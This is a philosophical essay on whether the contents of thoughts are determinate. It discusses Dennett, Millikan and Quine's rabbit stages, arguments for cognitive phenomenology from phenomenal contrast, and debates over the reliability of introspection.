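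In a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH*, Fred Adams says that Dennett and others confuse causal with semantic derivation. Content is semantically derived when a mind that already has content gives meaning to something else, as people do with road signs. The first mind on Earth had causes, but no earlier mind gave its thoughts their meanings. Haugeland's definition gives the same result, since it counts content as derived only if it comes from something else with the same content. Natural selection may explain why Ruth can think about rabbits, but it involves no earlier thought about rabbits that hers could derive from.

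This seems right about the word "derived", but Dennett could give up the word and still ask what fixes the content of a thought if no mind assigned it. Adams appeals to tracking theories such as Dretske's and Fodor's. Fodor's theory relies on an asymmetry. Suppose Fodor mistakes a cow for a horse and thinks "horse". He says that cows can have this effect on him only because "horse" already means horse, whereas horses would have it whether or not cows did. Dennett asks how Fodor knows that his thought doesn't mean "horse or other animal that looks like a horse", in which case he made no mistake about the cow. Dennett thinks Fodor must either appeal to introspection or ask what the mechanism is for, which takes him back to natural selection.

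Nanay objects that Dennett needs natural selection to explain why we have the traits we have, which the philosopher Elliott Sober denies it can do. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait that appeared in its mother by mutation, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies young. On Sober's view, mutation and inheritance explain why the animal has the trait, and its uncle's death makes no difference. Others think that many rounds of selection do help to explain such traits, so Dennett is relying on a disputed claim. But Millikan also explains content by what natural selection has selected for, so if Sober is right, her account of how our thoughts get determinate contents faces the same problem.

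### Does derived content have to be indeterminate?

Dennett thinks that if we are artifacts of natural selection, we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, since state Q's meaning changed without any change inside the machine. He also thinks it follows that when more than one account of what a state is for has good support, there is no deeper fact about which account is right, and so none about what the state means.

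Dennett gives the example of a visual mechanism, found in many animals including fish and humans, that responds strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. So the mechanism's response might mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you", "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett thinks we can defend some of these interpretations better than others by asking how the mechanism helps the animal. But he denies that nature contains anything like a user's manual that would settle which is correct.

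He thinks introspection makes this hard to accept, because our thoughts seem to us to have perfectly definite meanings. In his book on Wittgenstein, Kripke considers the response that it would be bizarre to lack direct access to whether one means "plus" or "quus". Dennett says we must give up either privileged access or the view that we are products of natural selection. But even if he is right, we can give up privileged access without accepting indeterminacy. Millikan rejects the idea that we have special access to our meanings, and still thinks most of them are fairly determinate.

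Bennett says he doesn't know what entitles Dennett to infer that our intentionality is indeterminate from the claim that it is derived. A road sign gives some reason to doubt the inference, since its meaning comes entirely from us and is still as clear as anyone could want. Dennett may have undermined one reason for expecting every thought to have exactly one content, which is the idea that thoughts carry their meaning within themselves. But to show that any thought is indeterminate, he needs a case where two interpretations fit equally well.

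Bennett accepts that there are such cases, and calls Dennett's argument for some indeterminacy unanswerable. His quarrel is with the two-bitser, which he thinks is a bad model of a mind:

- The wishes of the machine's Panamanian owners are facts about its present use, whereas facts about evolution concern an animal's origins.
- The machine's behaviour is so simple that we can say it makes no mistakes at all. This doesn't mean that we would have to say the same about animals.
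- The machine has nothing that resembles a goal. A thermostat at least does what will bring the room to a certain temperature, but a vending machine does nothing to get people to insert coins.

Bennett also thinks we can identify an animal's mistakes without knowing how it evolved, as people did for centuries before Darwin. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and occasionally a piece of bark that the wind blows past. We could say it always thinks it is catching a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks, correctly, that it is catching something small and dark. We can decide by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies and was mistaken about the bark.

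Dennett replies that this method is a version of his own. He too interprets animals by assuming that they are largely rational and by not attributing more sophisticated thoughts than their behaviour requires. He adds that one theorist may explain a range of behaviour by saying that the animal seeks food, where another sees only a long list of separate reflexes. But their disagreement about evolution makes little difference to Ruth's case. Bennett's method could show that she is thinking about a rabbit and not a hare, but it couldn't rule out that she is thinking about a rabbit stage, because whenever she feeds or chases a rabbit she also feeds or chases a stage of one.

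### Millikan on local indeterminacy

*Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan's paper addressed to Dennett, warns against confusing indeterminate evidence about the past with an indeterminate past. We may never learn why a mechanism spread through a population, but there can still be a fact about why it did. Millikan also denies that interpreting natural selection leads to the kind of indeterminacy that Quine and Davidson described. In their arguments, a change in one part of an interpretation can be balanced by changes elsewhere, as with the neighbour who called a hare a rabbit, but natural selection has no beliefs or inferences to balance in this way.

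Millikan accepts that some indeterminacy remains. A sense organ might be under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, just as the peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. The signal that makes a frog flick its tongue could mean that there is a fly, or food, or certain proteins, and she doubts that any principle would settle which. Indeterminacy can also arise when our minds work in conditions they aren't suited to. If you have met identical twins and taken them for one person, your thought may not be definitely about either of them. She says that in all these cases the indeterminacy doesn't spread from one thought to the rest.

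A note to Dennett's chapter contains the beginnings of a reply. Some evolutionary biologists point out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, not on their parts separately. We could therefore assign a different function to one part, adjust the functions of other parts to compensate, and still account for the organism's fitness. Indeterminacy about functions would then spread in the way Millikan denies. She could answer that only one of these accounts describes what the parts did for the organism's ancestors, and this answer seems to me more convincing.

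But even if indeterminacy doesn't spread, it might still be common. Suppose nothing settles whether the frog's signal means a fly or food, because the two nearly always came together in the history of frogs. Ruth's concept of a rabbit might then be indeterminate between rabbits and rabbit stages, which always come together, and each of her other concepts might have a similar problem of its own. Millikan expects most contents to be determinate "within quite closely defined limits". This helps Ruth only if rabbit stages fall outside those limits.

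### A crossword with two solutions

Millikan notes that Quine claims that translation is always indeterminate, whereas Dennett seems to vacillate. In one place he goes from saying that there may be no deeper facts about what people believe to saying that there are none. A small crossword of his helps to show how far he agrees with Quine. It has four rows and four columns, and two complete solutions:

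| Clue | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 across: Dirty stuff | SMUT | SLOP |
| 5 across: A great human need | HOPE | LOVE |
| 6 across: To make smooth | IRON | EVEN |
| 7 across: Movie actor | PENN | DERN |
| 1 down: Vehicle dependent on H₂O | SHIP | SLED |
| 2 down: We usually want this | MORE | LOVE |
| 3 down: Just above | UPON | OVER |
| 4 down: US state (abbreviation) | TENN | PENN |

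Dennett designed the puzzle to have two solutions that fit the clues about equally well, so there is no fact about which is the real one. But such puzzles are very hard to construct, because in both solutions every word must fit with the words that cross it. In a passage in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he endorses what he calls the cryptographer's maxim, that if you find one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one. He adds that in special circumstances there can be two. A person's behaviour over a lifetime provides far more clues than a crossword, so we should expect two very different interpretations of a person to fit equally well even less often.

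This makes Dennett's indeterminacy milder than Quine's in one respect. Quine thought every language could be translated in rival ways, but on Dennett's view Ruth's thoughts may nearly always have just one acceptable interpretation. They would then be determinate, even though no hidden fact made them so.

Dennett does think there can be real ties between interpretations. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which happens to be methane. Suppose we show them acetylene, a similar gas, and they call it "glug" too. Nothing they have done, or would do before learning some chemistry, settles whether they are making a mistake. He agrees with Quine that in such a case there is nothing to find out.

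The crossword is less helpful against Quine's own examples, because the rival interpretations his followers produce are easy to construct. Given one interpretation of Ruth's words, we can get another by mechanically permuting what the words refer to. This is more like filling in the crossword in code. If we replace each letter of a solution with the next letter of the alphabet, SMUT becomes TNVU, and all the words still cross correctly. Nobody would call this another solution, because crossword answers are supposed to be English words.

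Dennett would need a similar rule to exclude the interpretation on which Ruth is thinking about rabbit stages. He could say that an interpretation is correct only if it is among the most useful ones for understanding and predicting what people do, which would exclude rabbit stages because talk of them is needlessly complicated. Quine agreed that we should prefer the simpler interpretation for practical purposes, but he didn't think this made it the correct one.

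## Comparing hearing with understanding, and whether meaning is part of experience

Graham, Horgan and Tienson's answer to Quine depends on cognitive phenomenology, the experience that is supposed to belong to thinking itself. Philosophers who believe in it usually argue for it by comparing two experiences that are alike in everything the senses contribute but differ in what the person understands. If the two feel different, these philosophers conclude that understanding is part of experience.

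### Listening to the news in French

The British philosopher Galen Strawson gave the best-known example in 1994. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the same news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach both men, but only Jacques follows the news. Strawson thinks this makes an obvious difference to what listening is like, and he calls what Jacques has and Jack lacks "understanding-experience".

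Nobody can check this comparison directly, because it is between two men's experiences. Jack could learn French and listen again, but he would have to remember what the news sounded like years earlier. Other examples need only one person and a minute or two. The American philosopher Charles Siewert compares changes in a person's own thoughts from one moment to the next. Horgan and Tienson ask their readers to hear the ambiguous sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" first one way and then the other. "Time flies" can be a remark about how quickly life passes or an order to time flies in a race.

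Their oddest example is "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". Most people hear a list at first. But "to dog" means to follow, so this is an English sentence saying that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". Once you work this out, hearing it is no longer like hearing a list.

Cohen and Fulkerson (2025), in *A new obstacle for phenomenal contrast*, describe such arguments as inferences to the best explanation. Such an argument works only if the two experiences feel different and the difference in understanding best explains why. Its conclusion is stronger than the undisputed claim that understanding affects how we feel. Chudnoff, in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, states this conclusion as the claim that some cognitive states put us in phenomenal states "for which no wholly sensory states suffice". He counts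 mental images, emotions and bodily sensations as sensory, so none of these can account for the difference.

### Explaining the difference without an experience of meaning

Jesse Prinz, Michael Tye and Briggs Wright, and Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet are among the critics who think that more familiar kinds of experience do make the difference. In each example, something besides understanding may change:

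| Example | What else may differ |
|---|---|
| Jack and Jacques hear the news in French | Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a stream of sound. Jacques pictures the places in the news, and Jack is bored or uneasy. |
| "Visiting relatives can be boring", heard in two ways | The listener repeats the words to herself with a different stress. She pictures guests on her own sofa, or herself on somebody else's. |
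| "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" suddenly makes sense | She hears a pause after the third word, pays attention to the verbs and feels pleased that the sentence has become easy to follow. |

Pautz describes hearing a friend say, "Let's go to the bar later." If he knew no English, his auditory system would divide up the sounds differently. He wouldn't picture the local bar or want to ask what time, and he might feel some stress. A fair test would keep all these things the same and remove only the experience of meaning. Pautz can't imagine this, although he can easily imagine losing all his auditory experience and keeping the rest. Strawson suggested to him that he would just be very bored. Pautz doubts this, since he would still have all his actual feelings. He adds that boredom wouldn't capture the many differences there should be if each of his thoughts lost its own experience.

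Horgan and Tienson expected critics to appeal to inner speech. They reply that you can reach for a tool in a cabinet, thinking that it is there, while all your words go into a conversation about philosophy. This shows that inner speech can't explain every case, but you might still picture the tool or feel your arm getting ready to move. People with aphantasia, who lack mental imagery, may provide a better test. *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?* (Saad, 2024) lists research on their imageless thinking among the grounds for believing in irreducible experiences of thought. But people with aphantasia may still have words, emotions and bodily feelings, which critics could appeal to instead.

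In *On the Relationship Between Cognitive and Sensory Phenomenology*, Sacchi proposes supplementing the usual method with cases where the sounds change but the understanding stays the same, as Pitt (2024) explains in *The Quality of Thought*. Someone fluent in both English and Italian hears "A cat is on the mat" and then "Un gatto è sul tappeto". The sentences sound nothing like each other, so their sounds can't explain what the two experiences share. Pitt finds this convincing, but he thinks a determined critic could reply that the experiences may share only a general feeling of having understood, or the absence of bewilderment.

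Pitt firmly believes that there is an experience of thinking, but he doesn't think such comparisons are enough to prove it. He relies instead on the argument that we couldn't know immediately which conscious thoughts we are having unless each had a distinctive experience. He calls this experience "a thing for connoisseurs" and tries to explain why many people can't find it when they look for it. He says it is faint and brief, and inner speech may drown it out. We also look for it by thinking, which is like hunting for your glasses while you are wearing them.

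All this may be true, but it fits badly with Horgan and Tienson's claim that you "cannot miss" the experience if you pay attention. If only connoisseurs notice the experience, it probably doesn't explain why nearly everyone feels certain that their thoughts are definite.

Tye and Wright argue that thoughts can't have a phenomenal character of their own, because thoughts don't unfold over time and so can't be part of the stream of consciousness. Pitt replies that even a very short thought takes some time, and that it couldn't be conscious if it didn't.

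Carruthers and Veillet point out that someone could know every physical fact about colour vision and still not know what it is like to see red. They think phenomenal character always leaves a gap of this kind, and that the contents of thoughts never do. In reply, Pitt imagines a woman called Mary in a room with a device that stops her from thinking but doesn't affect her senses. He asks whether she would find out what thinking is like if someone switched the device off. Pitt says we can make sense of this question without assuming the answer, so such a gap is at least conceivable. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that Mary's experience would change in any way that Carruthers and Veillet couldn't explain.

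The philosopher Uriah Kriegel tries to rule out sensory explanations. He imagines Zoe, who has no sensations, images or emotions but can still do mathematics, so no change in her experience as she reasons could be sensory. Chudnoff thinks this argument has its own problems. *Cognitive Phenomenology*, a blog post, treats it as common ground that conscious thought without any sensory experience is hard to imagine, so our judgements about what Zoe's life is like are weak evidence. The usual argument includes only the claim that there is a felt difference, so Chudnoff adds a premise that describes it. One of his examples is the moment when a reader "sees" that if *a* is less than 1, then 2*a* is less than 2, and so 2 − 2*a* must be greater than 0.

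*Cognitive Phenomenology* also says that both sides tend to accept that hearing the sentence about dogs as a sentence feels different from hearing it as a list. Cohen and Fulkerson question even this. Someone who has learned a language has many new beliefs about what she hears, such as where one word ends and the next begins, or which phrase is an idiom. She can tell that something in her mind has changed, but she may be noticing the new beliefs rather than a change in what hearing is like. They add that we are poor judges of what causes our reactions. For example, a sentence may seem ungrammatical when it has only overloaded our working memory.

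Their objection works best for languages that people learn over years. When the sentence about dogs suddenly makes sense, few people will believe that only their opinions about grammar have changed. Most of us seem to notice a difference in experience, but we are much less able to tell whether understanding is part of that experience or only causes it.

### Feeling that you understand when you don't

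The general feeling of understanding that Pitt mentions would not help Horgan and Tienson. If the feeling is the same whether a sentence is about rabbits or income tax, Ruth may be able to tell from it that she has understood something, but it can't determine what she has understood.

It can also occur when there is nothing to understand. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), an article on the neuroscience of language, begins with some examples and then asks readers whether they realised that the last one made no sense. A well-known example from linguistics is "More people have been to Russia than I have." It sounds fine, and many people accept it until somebody asks what it means. The first half leads us to expect a second number of people, but "I have" doesn't supply one.

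*What does it mean to understand language?* suggests an explanation by arguing that deep understanding requires the brain's core language system to pass information to other systems, which build a model of what the words describe. If so, the core language system might process a sentence smoothly and give us the feeling of understanding before we have any definite idea of what the sentence says. The opening trick is only a demonstration and doesn't show how often this happens.

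Pitt says that nobody can seem to be thinking something without thinking it, just as nobody can seem to be in pain without being in pain. He could say that people who accept the sentence about Russia are thinking something, perhaps that many other people have been there. That is plausible for some of them, but others may have had only the general feeling of understanding and mistaken it for a definite thought. Pitt can allow this, because he accepts that our judgements about our experiences may be wrong. But then we can't conclude that we have had a thought with a definite content just because we feel that we have.

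A more ordinary mistake is to understand the wrong thing. In British politics, to table a motion is to put it forward for discussion, while in American politics it is to set it aside. An American who reads that a member of the British Parliament has tabled a motion may feel that she understands perfectly. She does have a definite thought, but not the one the writer meant, and she can't tell this from her feeling of understanding.

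Understanding can also occur without any distinctive feeling. In *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, Wilson (2003) accepted Horgan and Tienson's invitation to attend to his own experience. When he thought that George Bush was president, images and sounds from one of Bush's televised speeches came with the thought. When he had the same thought again after a short break, he found nothing in his experience related to Bush. He says he sometimes has the experience of understanding when he listens to speech and sometimes doesn't. Horgan and Tienson could reply that he overlooked the experience, but people's reports about such experiences vary a great deal.

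### Thinking "rabbit" and meaning "rabbit stage"

Horgan and Tienson claim that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts. Few people would deny this, but it is a bad comparison because the second thought takes more words, most people have to puzzle over it, and they may even picture something like a butcher's chart. Bailey and Richards can grant that a thought about tails feels different from a thought about subsets of tails, but they find the contrast between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts less convincing.

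A better comparison would keep the words the same, as the sentence about visiting relatives does. Ruth would think "There's a rabbit" twice, meaning a rabbit the first time and a rabbit stage the second. The two meanings of the sentence about visiting relatives involve different situations, which she can picture, but a picture of a rabbit is also a picture of a rabbit stage. She could remind herself before the second thought that "rabbit" now means "rabbit stage", but the reminder might explain any difference she felt. If she practised until she no longer needed the reminder, it is hard to see what would still feel different, though a defender could insist that something would.

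Even if Ruth did feel a difference, a rival interpretation could preserve it, as before, by changing what both thoughts are about. To refute Quine by comparison, she would have to know how her ordinary thought would feel if it were about rabbits and how it would feel if it were about rabbit stages. But she has only ever had her ordinary thought, and what that thought is about is in dispute. Similarly, someone who has only ever eaten one variety of apple can easily tell it from a pear but can't identify the variety by its taste.

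Horgan and Tienson argue that experience can do more than this. Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked, and imagine a brain in a vat whose experiences have always been exactly like yours. It too seems to see a crooked picture, and it would seem to itself to check in the same ways you would, for example by holding a level against the frame. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone determines what would make this visual experience accurate. They say the same about the thought that a picture behind you is crooked, because you understand in some sense how you could test it.

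Bailey and Richards object that being able to test a thought doesn't make its truth conditions part of how the thought feels. We never test most of our thoughts. And even if Horgan and Tienson are right about the picture, such tests wouldn't settle whether Ruth is thinking of a rabbit or a rabbit stage, because whatever would convince her that there is a rabbit in the garden would be just as good evidence that there is a rabbit stage there.

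Defenders have a more promising answer to Quine if they appeal to seeing, because that answer doesn't depend on an experience that many people can't find. Horgan and Tienson point out that we see even motionless objects as lasting through time. Pautz describes a hunter who attends to the whole rabbit rather than a part of it. Perhaps Ruth already sees the animal as a whole, lasting thing, and her thought inherits its content from what she sees.

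But one can still ask what makes Ruth's experience an experience of a single lasting rabbit and not of a continuous series of rabbit stages, since both would look the same. And if seeing settles what Ruth is thinking about, she doesn't need a special experience of thinking to settle it. That is close to Pautz's own view.

Rabbits are also an awkward example for defenders who think that what someone's experience is like depends only on what goes on inside her. Suppose Ruth had grown up with lookalikes instead of rabbits, as people on Twin Earth grow up with schmorses instead of horses. Her experiences could have been exactly the same, yet she would have been thinking about the lookalikes. Pautz notes that such defenders usually claim only that the experience of thinking determines the contents Ruth's thoughts would have in both cases, such as the contents of her thoughts about numbers.

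### Could a feeling have the structure of a thought?

Bailey and Richards doubt that any kind of experience could match the contents of thoughts closely enough to determine them. Mental images clearly don't. Someone who thinks that dinner will be meatloaf may picture a plate of it, but he could have the same thought while picturing his grandmother, who was famous for hers, or the singer Meat Loaf. Someone else may picture the plate of meatloaf while having a different thought, that soy-loaf would be healthier.

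So defenders usually say that the experience of thinking isn't sensory. Bailey and Richards then ask whether each thought has its own simple feeling. There are infinitely many things a person could think, because we can always combine concepts in new ways, and a finite mind can't have a separate simple feeling ready for each of them. The feelings must therefore combine too, but it is hard to see how they could combine in the right way. Compare these sentences:

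- There are subsets and there are rabbit tails and there are undetached rabbit parts.
- Undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets.

Even if thinking about subsets and thinking about undetached parts each have their own feeling, both sentences would involve the same feelings. Only the second says that some of these things have others. The experience would have to reflect this difference, and Bailey and Richards see no reason to think it does.

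Defenders could say that the experience of a thought has the same structure as the thought. Bailey and Richards reply that we would then be inferring the structure of the experience from the content of the thought, which gives us no reason to think that the experience determines the content. Pitt's theory avoids the question of which determines the other, because he thinks the content of a conscious thought is its phenomenal character. He must then rely on his other arguments to show that thoughts have such a character, since comparing hearing with understanding doesn't establish anything so specific.

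Strawson answers more bluntly. In a passage that Pautz quotes, he asks how experience could make content determinate and replies, "It just can." He adds that if God could look into his mind and knew what had caused his thoughts, God would know what he was thinking about. This reply isn't absurd, since explanations have to stop somewhere. But Quine's followers could say with equal justification that nothing makes content determinate, and Strawson gives them no reason to change their minds.

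Pautz argues that the idea that feeling determines the content of a thought has strange consequences. Suppose Elmer, the hunter, has one feeling when he says "There's a rabbit" and another when he says "There's an undetached rabbit part". Now suppose the two feelings had always been swapped, with everything else the same. When he said "There's a rabbit", Elmer would still be looking at the whole rabbit and would insist that he was thinking about the rabbit, not just a part of it. On this view, though, he would be thinking about a part, which Pautz finds absurd. Pautz also imagines a baby who, for a few seconds, has the feeling that goes with thinking that two plus two is four. He says the baby wouldn't be having that thought, because it can't count.

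Siewert says that the case of the baby is impossible, since no one could have such an experience without a good deal of other mental life. He may be right, and a defender could say the same about Elmer. But defenders also say that the experience of thinking is distinct from everything sensory, and Pautz asks why, in that case, one couldn't occur without the other. A defender could answer that some distinct things just are necessarily connected, as some philosophers believe an electron's charge and behavior are. Pautz suggests this reply himself but sees no reason to accept it.

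He also imagines a community exactly like ours in behaviour, brains and sensory experience, but without any special experience of thinking. Horgan and Graham say it is simply obvious that our thoughts generally have determinate contents. Their counterparts in this community would say so with the same confidence, but according to Horgan and Graham, these counterparts would be wrong. If people could be this sure and still be mistaken, Horgan and Graham's own certainty isn't good evidence that they are right. They could reply that their certainty rests on an experience their counterparts lack, but their counterparts would give the same reply.

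## Disagreement and error in reports of experience

Pitt is sure that there is an experience of thinking, while Wilson looked for one and sometimes found nothing. Perhaps their minds differ. If not, one of them is wrong about something that goes on in him all day. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that mistakes this large are common. Psychologists already knew that people misreport their motives and the causes of their choices. Schwitzgebel thinks we are poor judges even of our current experience, when we are calm and trying hard to get it right. If he is right, our impression that our thoughts are determinate could also be mistaken.

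### Emotion, eyesight and imagery

Schwitzgebel asks readers to recall something that still annoys them and attend to how it feels. He then asks whether the feeling is entirely in the body, whether it has a location, and whether joy always feels the same at its core. He expects most people to find these questions much harder to answer than how many wheels a car has. He also describes his wife telling him he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He reflects, finds no anger and says so, but he thinks she is usually right.

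None of this is experimental evidence. Schwitzgebel admits that he can't prove wrong a reader who finds the questions easy. Finding them hard shows ignorance rather than error. The story about the dishes does involve an error if his wife is right that he felt angry, but Ramm (2016) points out in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment* that the anger may not have been conscious when he denied feeling it.

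The example of eyesight has more evidence behind it. Most people Schwitzgebel asks say that they see a fairly wide area clearly at once, perhaps a square foot of a desk. Measurements show that we detect shape and colour precisely only in the central one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. Dennett suggested a test in which a person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card they haven't looked at out to one side, and slowly brings it towards the centre. Most people are astonished at how close the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

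Schwitzgebel accepts that the card shows only what people can detect. Their experience might still be sharp, because the brain might fill in details from memory. To show that it isn't, he relies on informal interviews in which he asks people to attend to the areas they are not looking at. Most conclude that their experience becomes much less clear only a few degrees from the centre. So the last step of the argument also depends on introspection, by people he has coached. He replies that they changed their minds about a basic feature of their experience, so they were wrong either before or after. Ramm suggests they may have been right both times, if they first described ordinary vision, in which the eyes keep moving, and later described vision with a fixed gaze.

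For mental images, Schwitzgebel again relies partly on his readers' uncertainty, this time about how much of a house they picture is detailed at once and how stable the image is. He also draws on studies that found little connection between how vivid people say their images are and how well they do on tasks that seem to need imagery. Ramm cites a 2011 experiment that points the other way. When each eye sees a different pattern, people usually see one pattern at a time, and imagining one of them beforehand makes them more likely to see it. This effect was stronger when people said the image had been more vivid, so they seem to have been judging something real about their images.

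### A vote on the experience of thinking

Schwitzgebel's example about thought comes closest to the question of determinacy. In 2002 about two dozen philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar in Santa Cruz, California, discussing whether mental states are about things partly because of experience, and especially whether thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. In a poll at the end of the week, seventeen said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Schwitzgebel recalls that only he and Maja Spener said they didn't know.

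His argument from this disagreement runs roughly as follows:

1. Careful people who introspect in good conditions contradict one another about whether thinking has its own phenomenal character.
2. Their experiences don't differ enough to make them all right.
3. So many of them are wrong about a basic feature of their own experience.
4. They reached their answers in the way people normally judge their experience.
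5. So that way of judging experience is unreliable, even in good conditions.

If everyone at the seminar had the same kind of experience, at least eight of the twenty-five who took sides were wrong, and possibly seventeen.

The claim that people who report different experiences actually have similar ones is the easiest to question. Schwitzgebel supports it by comparing minds with bodies. People's feet vary in shape, but they all have skin on the outside, and nobody has a liver made of rubber. He thinks it would be surprising if minds varied much more than bodies do when people behave so similarly. He allows that it would count against the claim if such people also performed differently on suitable tests.

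Later experiments found such differences in imagery. When people with aphantasia imagined one of two competing patterns, it had almost no effect on what they saw. So some disagreements about imagery probably reflect real differences between people. But nobody has a comparable test for an experience of thinking, and the philosophers on both sides seem to think equally well.

Perhaps people's experiences are alike until they introspect, and introspecting then strengthens the experience of thinking in some and eliminates it in others. Schwitzgebel replies that we could then learn little about ordinary experience by introspecting. On this view, someone who changed her mind about what her experience was like would also have been right both times but would not have noticed that her experience had changed.

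The dispute might also be partly verbal. Schwitzgebel suspects this of the disagreement among the eight who voted no, some of whom said that thought has no phenomenal character and others that it has only the character of images. But he doesn't think a verbal difference explains the main dispute. He asks us to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any pictures or words, and see whether anything is left. That question isn't merely verbal, but the answer depends partly on what one counts as a picture or a word.

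Training in introspection didn't settle a similar dispute a century ago. Kriegel (2013), in *A hesitant defense of introspection*, recalls that the psychologist Edward Titchener and his students all denied that there are thoughts without images, while Oswald Külpe and his students all said there are. The two laboratories also disagreed about how many simple elements experience contains, with Titchener counting 42,415 and Külpe 11,000. Since opinion divided so neatly by laboratory, the psychologists' theories probably influenced what they reported.

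### Why would thoughts seem determinate if they weren't?

The argument from disagreement doesn't apply directly to felt determinacy, because hardly anyone disagrees about that. Even Dennett accepts that our thoughts seem definite. Introspection could also be unreliable in general and still be right here, just as someone with a terrible memory for names still remembers her own.

But people can agree and still be wrong. Before they try the playing card experiment, most people agree that they see a wide area clearly. If Schwitzgebel is right, this is a widespread mistake, and he can explain it. When you wonder whether the stapler on your desk looks clear, you look at it, and it does. The same happens with the pen, so you conclude that everything was clear all along. Schwitzgebel notes that others have compared this to thinking that the light in a refrigerator is always on because it is on whenever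 you open the door.

A sceptic about determinacy needs a similar explanation. Rosenberg suggested that silent words help to give us the impression that our thoughts are about things. Someone who rejects his claim that they are about nothing can still use part of this suggestion. Suppose Ruth asks herself what she is thinking:

1. She answers with a sentence, "There's a rabbit in the garden."
2. The sentence consists of definite words. It contains "rabbit", not "hare" or "rabbit stage".
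3. If she asks what "rabbit" refers to, she answers "rabbits", which seems to leave nothing open.
4. She concludes that her thought is as definite as her words.

Every time she checks, she finds another definite sentence, just as the stapler is clear every time she looks at it. This would explain why almost everyone has the impression and why thinking harder doesn't remove it. It also fits the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which seems to have a definite meaning until somebody asks what it is.

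Schwitzgebel describes another habit that could have the same effect. He knows his burrito has cheese in it and says it tastes "cheesy", without a very clear idea of what that taste involves. He suspects he is partly inferring what his experience is like from what he knows about the burrito. Ruth may likewise describe her thought by describing the rabbit in front of her. Because the rabbit is definite, she may assume her thought is too.

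The explanation from sentences has some difficulty with ambiguity. When Ruth says "Visiting relatives can be boring", her words have two meanings, but she feels that she means only one, so the impression of definiteness can't come just from hearing the words. A sceptic could answer that Ruth is ready to add "I mean going to see them", and that this second sentence makes the thought seem definite. People also sometimes reject several ways of putting a thought before they find the right one, so something must guide them before they have the sentence. It need only be definite enough to exclude the descriptions they rejected, but that is already some definiteness without a sentence. Anyone who has definite thoughts without any words would be a more serious problem for the explanation.

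Such an explanation weakens the impression as evidence more the more often indeterminate thoughts would seem determinate. For example, someone might start with 50 per cent confidence that their thoughts are determinate, and assume that determinate thoughts always seem determinate. If indeterminate thoughts always would too, the impression should leave their confidence at 50 per cent. If only 80 per cent of them would, it should raise their confidence to about 56 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, but the impression is strong evidence only if indeterminate thoughts would seldom seem determinate.

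### Defences of introspection

Kriegel thinks that critics expect too much of introspection. He proposes two minimal requirements:

- People are more likely to have an experience if they seem to find it by introspection than if they don't.
- They are more likely to seem to find it if they have it than if they don't.

He suggests that introspection is about as trustworthy as our sense of smell, which isn't very good but still tells us something. He adds that we agree about experience far more often than we disagree, and that we take this agreement for granted. Nobody disputes, for example, that toothache is unpleasant or that pink looks more like red than like blue.

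These requirements seem modest, and introspection may well meet them for many kinds of experience. It may even meet them for some kinds of determinacy, since Ruth can probably tell a clear thought from the muddled ones she has while falling asleep. But global indeterminacy would affect her clearest thoughts as much as her muddled ones. If every thought that seems clear also seems determinate in Quine's sense, whether or not it is determinate, introspection fails Kriegel's second requirement in this case.

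Ramm defends introspection by arguing that most of its errors come from three things that also cause mistakes about the outside world: inattention, limited working memory and a lack of suitable concepts. People concentrating on a basketball game may fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. We can hold only about four items in mind at once, whether we are looking at a picture or imagining one. Someone who has never learned to recognise her own jealousy may mistake it for annoyance. If these are the causes, introspective errors give us no reason to suspect a faulty process peculiar to introspection.

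Ramm doesn't deny that we may make more errors about experience than about the world, since thoughts and emotions change quickly. But on his account, we are usually right about an experience that is intense and stable, if we attend to it and have the right concepts. That is why nobody with a severe toothache doubts that they have one. Tim Bayne and Maja Spener, whom Ramm cites, also think it would be perverse to doubt such judgements. Bayne has since asked why some kinds of experience are harder to introspect than others. On this view, introspection is reliable for some judgements and not for others.

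Ruth's judgement that she is thinking about a rabbit does fairly well by Ramm's standards. The thought is simple, she is attending to it, and she has the concept. Her judgement that it isn't about a rabbit stage does less well, even after somebody explains what a rabbit stage is. However long she attends to the thought, it isn't clear what she should look for. The playing card gives people some evidence about their eyesight that doesn't depend on introspection, but Ruth has no similar way to test whether her thought is determinate.

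In *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, Giustina and Kriegel (2017) trace introspective errors to the use of concepts. They distinguish being aware of your hunger from being aware that you are hungry. Only the second requires you to classify the experience, and they think mistakes arise when you do so. For example, a patient whose tooth is numb may mistake the pressure of the dentist's drill for a dull pain and later correct himself, although the feeling hasn't changed. They also argue that awareness of the experience itself is infallible, but this depends on a theory of consciousness that they assume and don't defend in the paper.

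Their distinction gives little support to felt determinacy. When Ruth judges that her thought is about rabbits, or that it has exactly one content, she is classifying it, and she might classify it wrongly even if her awareness of it were perfect.

Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that people often misjudge their experience, but denies that their experience ever misleads them. Suppose somebody threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that you feel burning heat. According to Smithies, the cold feeling justifies you in believing that your neck feels cold, but you fail to use that justification. In a convincing visual illusion, by contrast, your evidence does support a false belief.

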